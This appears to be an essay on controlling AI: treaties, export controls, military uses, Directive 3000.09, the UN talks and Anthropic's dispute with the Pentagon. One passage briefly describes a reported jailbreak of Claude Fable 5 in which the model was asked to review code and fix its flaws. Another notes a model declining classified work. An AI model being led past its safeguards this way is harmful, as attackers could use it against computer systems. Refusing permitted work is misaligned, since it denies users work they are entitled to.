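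Chemical weapons were harder to eliminate. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use them in war but could still make them. The main powers of the Second World War built up large stocks and hardly used them against each other in battle, partly for fear of retaliation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession and set up an inspectorate. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some governments used the weapons anyway. Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and Syria carried out chemical attacks even after joining the convention.

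The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, and lost little by doing so because it had nuclear weapons and germs are unreliable on a battlefield. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

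Like CFCs, AI has few essential producers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. In other respects, AI is harder to restrict than CFCs were. From outside, a data centre training a model to hack looks much like one training a model to write office software, so cheating would be hard to detect without an inspection agency. Governments also expect great economic and military benefits from AI that no existing substitute would provide.

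These treaties banned particular products and uses rather than chemistry, biology or refrigeration as a whole. By analogy, a ban on certain autonomous weapons has a better chance than a ban on capable models.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government has already shown how quickly it can stop a model that one company runs. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two products used the same underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had more safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying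 Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched off both products for everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way to get round ("jailbreak") Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the public had no government evidence to compare with its account. If Anthropic was right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders and did little to stop attackers.

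On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak. According to Reuters, the company had also promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

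The order worked because Anthropic, an American company, held the weights. If Anthropic had published them, the order would have achieved almost nothing. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

### Controls on chips and remote access

Governments can control chips more easily than software because each chip has to be manufactured and shipped. The United States bans exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 it relaxed the rules for some less advanced ones. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials now review exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, whereas before they presumed they would refuse them.

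The export ban still allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to close this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a small fraction of what developers use to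 train a leading model, so the rule covers any serious attempt to build one but exempts small jobs. Linked data centres count as one, to stop companies from splitting a large job between sites.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

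It is too early to measure results. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Enforcement will depend heavily on what exporters know, or make the effort to find out, about the final users. The record so far is not reassuring. In May, Quartz (2026) reported suspicions that Chinese firms had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

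The November rule also abolished the separate export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 but the government never enforced. American policy now relies mainly on restricting the means of training and running models. These restrictions can slow the development of future Chinese models and limit how many customers they serve, but they don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

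### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The benefit of withholding a powerful model depends on how soon people can download a similar one. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. In April, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored about 152 on Epoch AI's capability index. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap, so the lag in months is approximate.

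The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Semafor reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months.

Test scores may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, and predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will soon have trouble raising money. If so, open models could fall further behind. But an attacker may not need a robust model, since one that fails nine times out of ten can still break into a computer if the attacker keeps trying.

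### Stopping, delaying and raising the cost

A developer or government can stop all use of a model only while it can reach everyone who holds the weights. It can also stop particular uses among people who obey the law, as treaties have done for whole classes of weapons in most countries.

Most other controls only delay the spread of a technology. Withholding a model that is good at hacking may give defenders about half a year before anyone can download an equivalent, and chip controls may hold rivals back for longer. But half a year is far too short to negotiate a treaty. Even the Montreal Protocol, a quick success, came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

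Controls make an AI technology more expensive for a wealthy state, or for anyone who already has the weights, but don't stop them from using it. A wealthy state can smuggle chips, hire experienced engineers and build its own data centres. Controls are still worth imposing, because many fraudsters and small groups can't afford the extra expense.

Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible counts most strongly against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can undo publication. But keeping the weights private leaves the power to withdraw a model with one company and the government that can give it orders. In June 2026 that government shut off a product available to hundreds of millions of people and did not publish its evidence. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process established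 by law.

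## Can building AI for armed forces be morally justified?

Even a developer that keeps its model's weights private does not know which wars a military customer will fight. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran offer the best evidence of the consequences of building AI for armed forces, although much of that evidence comes from governments at war, manufacturers and anonymous officers.

### AI in recent wars

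In Ukraine, both armies use AI mainly to find targets and to steer drones at the end of a flight. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its Avengers software spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and cameras. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres, so the pilot locks on to a vehicle and the drone then follows it by camera. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this autonomous steering raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Neither army publishes how often the software causes a strike on the wrong target.

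A person still picks the target in that arrangement, but Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for and choose targets itself. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones have struck independently in a few places but not on a large scale. In August, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed any such use. That month, however, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called these weapons "already a reality". Definitions probably explain much of the difference, because the ICRC's definition also covers missile defences that armies have operated for decades.

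Keeping a person in control of a weapon does not protect civilians if that person means to kill them. UN human rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Most of those drones had a human pilot watching live video. In 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson, and called the killings crimes against humanity.

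The best-known AI systems used in Gaza recommend targets to Israeli intelligence officers. The Gospel suggests buildings, and Lavender suggests people. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male. By these accounts, the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, it included about 3,700 people by mistake. The officers also said that early in the war the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike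 on a junior militant.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths, without separating civilians from fighters. Nobody has published how many strikes began with a software recommendation.

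The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israel had used an AI audio tool to locate a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, from his phone calls. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, found that the strike on him in October 2023 killed more than 125 civilians. The software apparently helped to find the right man, but the civilians died because people decided to bomb him where he was, with the weapons they chose.

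American forces used AI in at least two operations in 2026. In January they seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that, according to the country's interior minister, killed about 100 people. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Anthropic's Claude, but did not establish what for. On 28 February the United States and Israel began an attack on Iran. According to The Washington Post, officers used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir that included Claude. It suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, confirmed that they used AI tools to sift data and said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

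On that first day a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported more than 160 deaths, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces responsible and that they had relied on old data. The building had once been part of the naval base next door. The paper's sources thought human error was a more likely cause than AI. Even so, a targeting system that uses an out-of-date database will repeat the database's errors, and an army that attacks 1,000 targets in a day has little time to notice them.

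### Self-defence and deterrence

People who build military AI usually justify their work first by appealing to self-defence. The UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack, as do most moral theories other than pacifism. If Ukrainians may shoot at an invading tank, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for an engineer to help them hit it. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, so drones that reach their targets four times as often may make the difference between holding a town and losing it.

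This argument is strong for helping a particular defender in a particular war, but weaker for selling to an army in general, because an army keeps its software from one war to the next. An engineer who wanted to help defend Estonia might find her work used against Iran in a war she considers unjust. She can't avoid the problem by waiting for a just war to start, since an army needs years to buy equipment, test it and train with it. But she can judge the institution in advance by how it has used force, who can stop it, and whether it investigates its own mistakes.

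Supporters also argue that a well-armed democracy deters attack, and that a democracy that abstained from building military AI would leave the most capable weapons to aggressors. President Trump made this argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The argument concerns the balance between states, and does not settle whether an individual engineer can excuse her part by saying that someone else would build the system.

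Critics usually reply that rivals arm in response, leaving everyone with more dangerous weapons and nobody safer. AI is also an awkward deterrent, because an enemy has to know about a weapon to fear it, and demonstrating the software gives the enemy a chance to study it. The advantage may not last either, because models and methods spread quickly. In Ukraine, each side has repeatedly copied the other's drone tactics within months. Nobody can yet point to a war that AI prevented, although successful deterrence leaves little evidence. Ukraine's experience supports the narrower conclusion that a country under attack may badly need these tools.

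### The duty to protect soldiers

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and former air force officer, made the best-known argument from soldiers' safety in *Moral Predators* (2010). Strawser argued that a commander who orders soldiers to do something good must not expose them to a lethal risk that doesn't help achieve it. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person can, the commander should send the robot. Likewise, an army fighting a just war has a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft if they do the job as well as aircraft with a pilot on board. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to keep pilots on board.

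Strawser attached two conditions. The war, or at least the mission, has to be just, and the safer weapon must not make it harder to tell fighters from civilians. The second condition matters in practice. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA studied classified American data from a year of the war in Afghanistan and found, in 2013, that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a piloted aircraft. Lewis thought better training could narrow the gap. The finding doesn't refute the duty, but it means an army has to check who bears the risk its own soldiers no longer face.

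Strawser defended remotely piloted aircraft and treated weapons that choose their own targets as a separate moral problem. His argument also covers software that plans safer supply routes or spots mines. It extends to an autonomous weapon only if that weapon is at least as good as the soldier it replaces at distinguishing combatants from civilians.

### Could machines fight more lawfully than people?

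International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to fire first to protect itself, feels no fear or wish for revenge, and could record and report what the soldiers beside it do.

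Arkin had good grounds for his low opinion of human soldiers' ethical standards. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. As a remedy, he proposed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It would compare each proposed attack with a stored set of legal constraints, estimate the damage to civilians and their property, and block the shot if it broke a rule.

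Critics doubt that anyone can write those constraints down. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shepherd guarding his flock or a soldier trying to surrender, and telling which takes some understanding of people. Weighing civilian lives against the destruction of a bridge requires a value judgement. Arkin replies that the machine needs only to do better than human beings, and that armies should confine it to narrow situations until it does. He supported a moratorium in the meantime. Current models interpret scenes and instructions far better than the software of 2009, which helps his case, but no army has published a trial comparing an autonomous weapon with soldiers on the same task.

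More accurate targeting may not reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose an army strikes 50 targets a week and 20 per cent of the strikes, or ten, are mistakes. New software halves the error rate to 10 per cent but finds enough targets for 200 strikes a week, so the army now makes 20 mistaken strikes a week. Unless the software shortens the war by at least half, more people die by mistake.

Something like this may have happened in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in one day. The gains in precision that Arkin hoped for are possible, but only if commanders use the technology to be more careful, and they can also use it to strike more often.

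### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the most influential argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot.

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
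2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. It would be unfair to blame the designers. They may have warned the army that the weapon would make mistakes, and if it learns and chooses for itself, they can't predict or control everything it does.
4. It would be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders did not determine which target the machine would choose.
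5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because responsibility implies that punishment would be possible, and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Philosophers now call this the responsibility gap. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who has enough independence to act against orders but not enough moral understanding to be held responsible.

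Most critics attack the fourth premise. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do has made a choice and can be held responsible for it. We hold a man responsible when he lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, even though he did not choose which child it would bite. Sparrow foresaw this reply and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as machines grew more independent. He is right that the commander in his example is not guilty of murder, but the commander could still be guilty of recklessness.

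It is harder to blame anyone when a weapon passed demanding tests, was used by a careful commander and still killed the wrong people. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such weapons to bridges. Engineers accept that a bridge has a very small chance of collapsing even if everyone does the job properly. Society decides how much risk to tolerate, and blames the engineers if the bridge exceeds it. Simpson and Müller argue that an army could justly use a weapon that met a strict enough standard and put civilians at less risk than the alternatives, even though some deaths would be nobody's fault.

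Human warfare also falls short of the first premise. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, and the aid organisation did not get the independent investigation it asked for.

Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against weapons that nobody has tested well enough to predict. It does not apply directly to decision-support systems, since a person approves each strike. But an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a name can do little to verify it, and most of the blame for the resulting errors belongs to the commanders who set that pace. In Gaza and Iran, plenty of people could answer for the decisions, but secrecy has been the obstacle to holding them responsible.

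### Human dignity

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if a commander always took the blame. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a decision to kill resembles a legal judgement. He reasoned that a court has to consider the person in front of it, and that a verdict from an automatic process would be unjust even if it were correct. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, similarly told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a machine, which has neither morality nor a life to lose, should not have the power to kill people, and he called for a moratorium.

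This argument has become central to the diplomatic campaign. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported that the heads of the UN and the Red Cross called the targeting of people by machines a "moral red line" in August 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quoted an ICRC expert who said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

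An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that older weapons are no more respectful. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away knows nothing about the people in it. It also seems strange to tell a family that their son would have died with more dignity if a frightened 19-year-old had shot him. And if machines killed fewer civilians, accepting the dignity argument would mean accepting extra deaths so that a human makes the decision to kill.

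A defender of Asaro can accept that last point, because protecting rights often means giving up other benefits. We don't allow secret trials even if they would convict more of the guilty. But the comparison with artillery narrows Asaro's argument, which gives no reason to object to a weapon that shoots down missiles or empty drones. The argument is strongest where a machine picks out individual people from data about them. Lavender did this, if the officers' account is accurate. A human approved each name, but 20 seconds is too short to consider a person in the way Asaro has in mind.

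### Speed and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it led American Patriot air-defence crews to shoot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews were technically in control throughout, but they had only seconds to act and trusted the system, which had classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

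Training and design can reduce the bias. An interface can show why the software suggested a target and how often similar suggestions have been wrong, or prompt the officer for an opinion before showing the suggestion. In a 2024 study of 9,000 people in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-trust it, while those who knew more were better at deciding when to rely on it. That is encouraging, but an army that buys software to go faster will be tempted to skip the extra steps.

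Whether speed is worth the risk depends on the target. A ship's crew has less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and a slower but more thorough system would get them killed. Officers compiling a list of people to bomb in their homes have more time. Software that saves their analysts hours could let them check each name more carefully, but according to accounts from Gaza, the army used it to get through more names.

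### Easier wars and repression at home

In their August appeal, the UN and the ICRC also warned against weapons that "make it easier to wage war". The reasoning is that voters and politicians hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in survey experiments that Americans were more willing to support a drone attack than an attack by ground troops. The United States has also used drones for years in countries where it would probably not have sent an army, such as Pakistan and Yemen.

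Strawser's supporters answer that this objection would equally be a reason to take away soldiers' body armour, and nobody thinks a government should endanger its troops to make itself more cautious. That reply is persuasive about a war already under way, but a developer deciding whether to build a weapon has to think about wars that have not started. The attack on Iran is weak evidence of whether AI makes governments more willing to start wars, because the United States and Israel had powerful air forces long before they had AI and had also bombed Iran the year before.

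Governments can also turn military technology on their own people. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that police in Xinjiang used to gather data on the region's residents, most of them Muslims. A subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor had developed the app, which fed a central system that flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or leaving home by the back door. Autonomous weapons would add another danger, because they would carry out an order to fire on a crowd that soldiers might refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

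The best answer is that a democracy can forbid such uses by law. NSPM-11 directs American agencies not to use AI to censor speech or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". That wording permits any surveillance that is authorised and lawful, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service. The protection therefore depends on the courts and legislature that enforce it. Police forces can also buy face recognition and data analysis from ordinary companies, so refusing military contracts would not remove the risk.

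### Weapons, target lists and paperwork

The objections weaken as the software's role moves further from the killing. All of them apply to an autonomous weapon that targets people. A decision-support system avoids Sparrow's responsibility gap on paper, but automation bias is a greater worry with it than with most weapons. Decision-support systems may also affect more people, and they are what armies have actually used on a large scale.

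Most military AI is office software, and the objections about machines and killing hardly apply to it. A chatbot that drafts pension letters doesn't violate anyone's dignity. The remaining objection is complicity, since office software helps an army run and the army may be fighting an unjust war. Michael Walzer draws a useful distinction in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) when he asks which civilian workers an enemy may attack. He separates people who make what soldiers need to fight, such as shells, from people who make what soldiers need to live, such as food. By analogy, a company that supplies payroll software is in much the same position as one that supplies bread. Software that schedules bomb deliveries is closer to the shells, even if it looks identical to a warehouse program.

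So an engineer may reasonably accept the personnel contract, ask hard questions about the targeting contract and refuse to work on the anti-personnel weapon. But if the system is a general-purpose model, the army may use it for both personnel work and targeting.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023 without changing its core, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, the revision appeared intended to make such weapons easier to introduce by clarifying the review they must pass.

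According to Lawfare, the directive determines which systems need extra scrutiny but prohibits no particular type. Many people wrongly believe that it bans autonomous weapons or requires a human to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required the review.

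The directive's definitions leave out much of what armies now do with AI. A drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and normally needs no senior review. Software that recommends targets, such as Maven, normally needs none either. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons at all. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some new design and review requirements in the revised version but criticised its changes to definitions.

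NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 version is still in force. People still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. A Senate committee has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its vote does not make them law.

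The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon may soon have to review a great many ordinary weapons under a directive written for occasional reviews of unusual ones.

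### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they have almost no binding international rules specifically for these weapons. They have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

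ThePrint reported in March 2026 that an expert group preparing for a treaty had drafted text calling for "context appropriate human judgment and control". In August, the ICRC (2026) told the group that the draft captured much of the common ground but that a treaty would need several further elements. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. This proposal follows the moral arguments fairly closely, since unpredictability creates Sparrow's responsibility gap and the dignity argument is about human targets.

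The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

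The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, and only afterwards will governments decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributes the lack of a mandate to Russia, while JURIST and the activists also blame the United States.

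The view that existing law is enough is partly right. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons, whatever technology an army uses, and the attacks around Kherson were illegal without any new treaty. But existing law does not specify how well a user must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour, or how long a person must spend on a decision for it to count as human judgement. The moral case for autonomous weapons depends on the answers, and governments that want few restrictions benefit from leaving these questions open.

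In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wants to move the issue to another forum. Willing governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without the United States, Russia or China. Such treaties bind only the countries that join, and several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. If campaigners won a similar ban on autonomous weapons but the United States stayed out, a company supplying the American forces would have a customer that could still lawfully do everything it could do before.

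## Can a company limit what the military does with its AI?

An AI company can try to restrict military uses of its AI that no treaty or domestic law forbids. Companies have tried public promises, contract terms, training their models to refuse certain requests, and keeping the models on their own computers. Classified networks weaken most of these methods because the developer usually can't see what happens there.

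### Contract terms, trained refusals and control of the computers

A usage policy sets contractual rules for what customers may do with a developer's model. The developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but first has to discover the violation. Large customers often negotiate their own version of the policy.

Training a model to refuse certain requests puts the limit into the weights, so it applies no matter whose computers run the model. But the model can't always tell what a request is for. An analyst who asks it to match names with addresses might be looking for foreign agents or for people who attended a protest, and the two requests may look identical. A developer can also relax the refusals for a particular customer. Anthropic built "Claude Gov" models for national-security agencies partly because ordinary Claude may decline to work with classified material.

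Developers also run filters and monitoring programs alongside their models, but this requires access to the computers the models run on. A developer that hosts its own model can look for suspicious patterns and close an account. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and in September it cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. This shows that a company can enforce its terms against an army, but Microsoft acted only after the journalists' report. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data elsewhere.

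A company that supplies AI for a classified network doesn't usually run the computers there. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its lawsuits against the Pentagon, states that once the military is using Claude on a partner's platform, Anthropic has no access to the model, can't run monitoring software and can't directly see what people do with it. Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests each version before deploying it. Anthropic had a legal interest in appearing powerless, but classified networks normally work this way. The company can still apply pressure, more slowly, by withholding the next version. A developer therefore can't check whether the military is keeping to a contractual limit on classified work, and may learn of a breach only from news reports.

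### Promises that companies made and withdrew

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. Days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue other work with armed forces. The Pentagon found other contractors, and Maven grew into the targeting platform that American officers used against Iran in 2026.

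OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then deleted those words, as The Intercept noticed, but kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. It said the change would allow projects such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA. By December it had partnered with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

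Google dropped its 2018 weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security. Google could have made the same argument in 2018. Google and OpenAI had made their promises to the public, so they could withdraw them without anyone's agreement.

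### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's limits on military use were in a contract. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and in 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy prohibited several uses, including lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon did not object at the time, and the Pentagon's security agency later gave the company Top Secret clearances after 18 months of vetting.

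In September 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the military's general AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill civilians or American troops, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans. For example, American agencies can buy location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine these records, which are too numerous for an analyst to go through, into profiles of almost everyone.

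Both limits were narrower than news coverage often suggested. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because they were not yet reliable enough, so better models might remove the objection. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans. Neither limit prevented Claude from suggesting targets to officers who made the final decision.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company dictating how it made operational decisions. In a 9 January memo quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". If both sides meant what they said, neither currently wanted the disputed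 uses, and they disagreed about who would decide if the Pentagon changed its mind.

### The ultimatum and the two designations

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

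Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and was free to choose another contractor, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. The attack on Iran, in which officers reportedly used Claude, began on 28 February.

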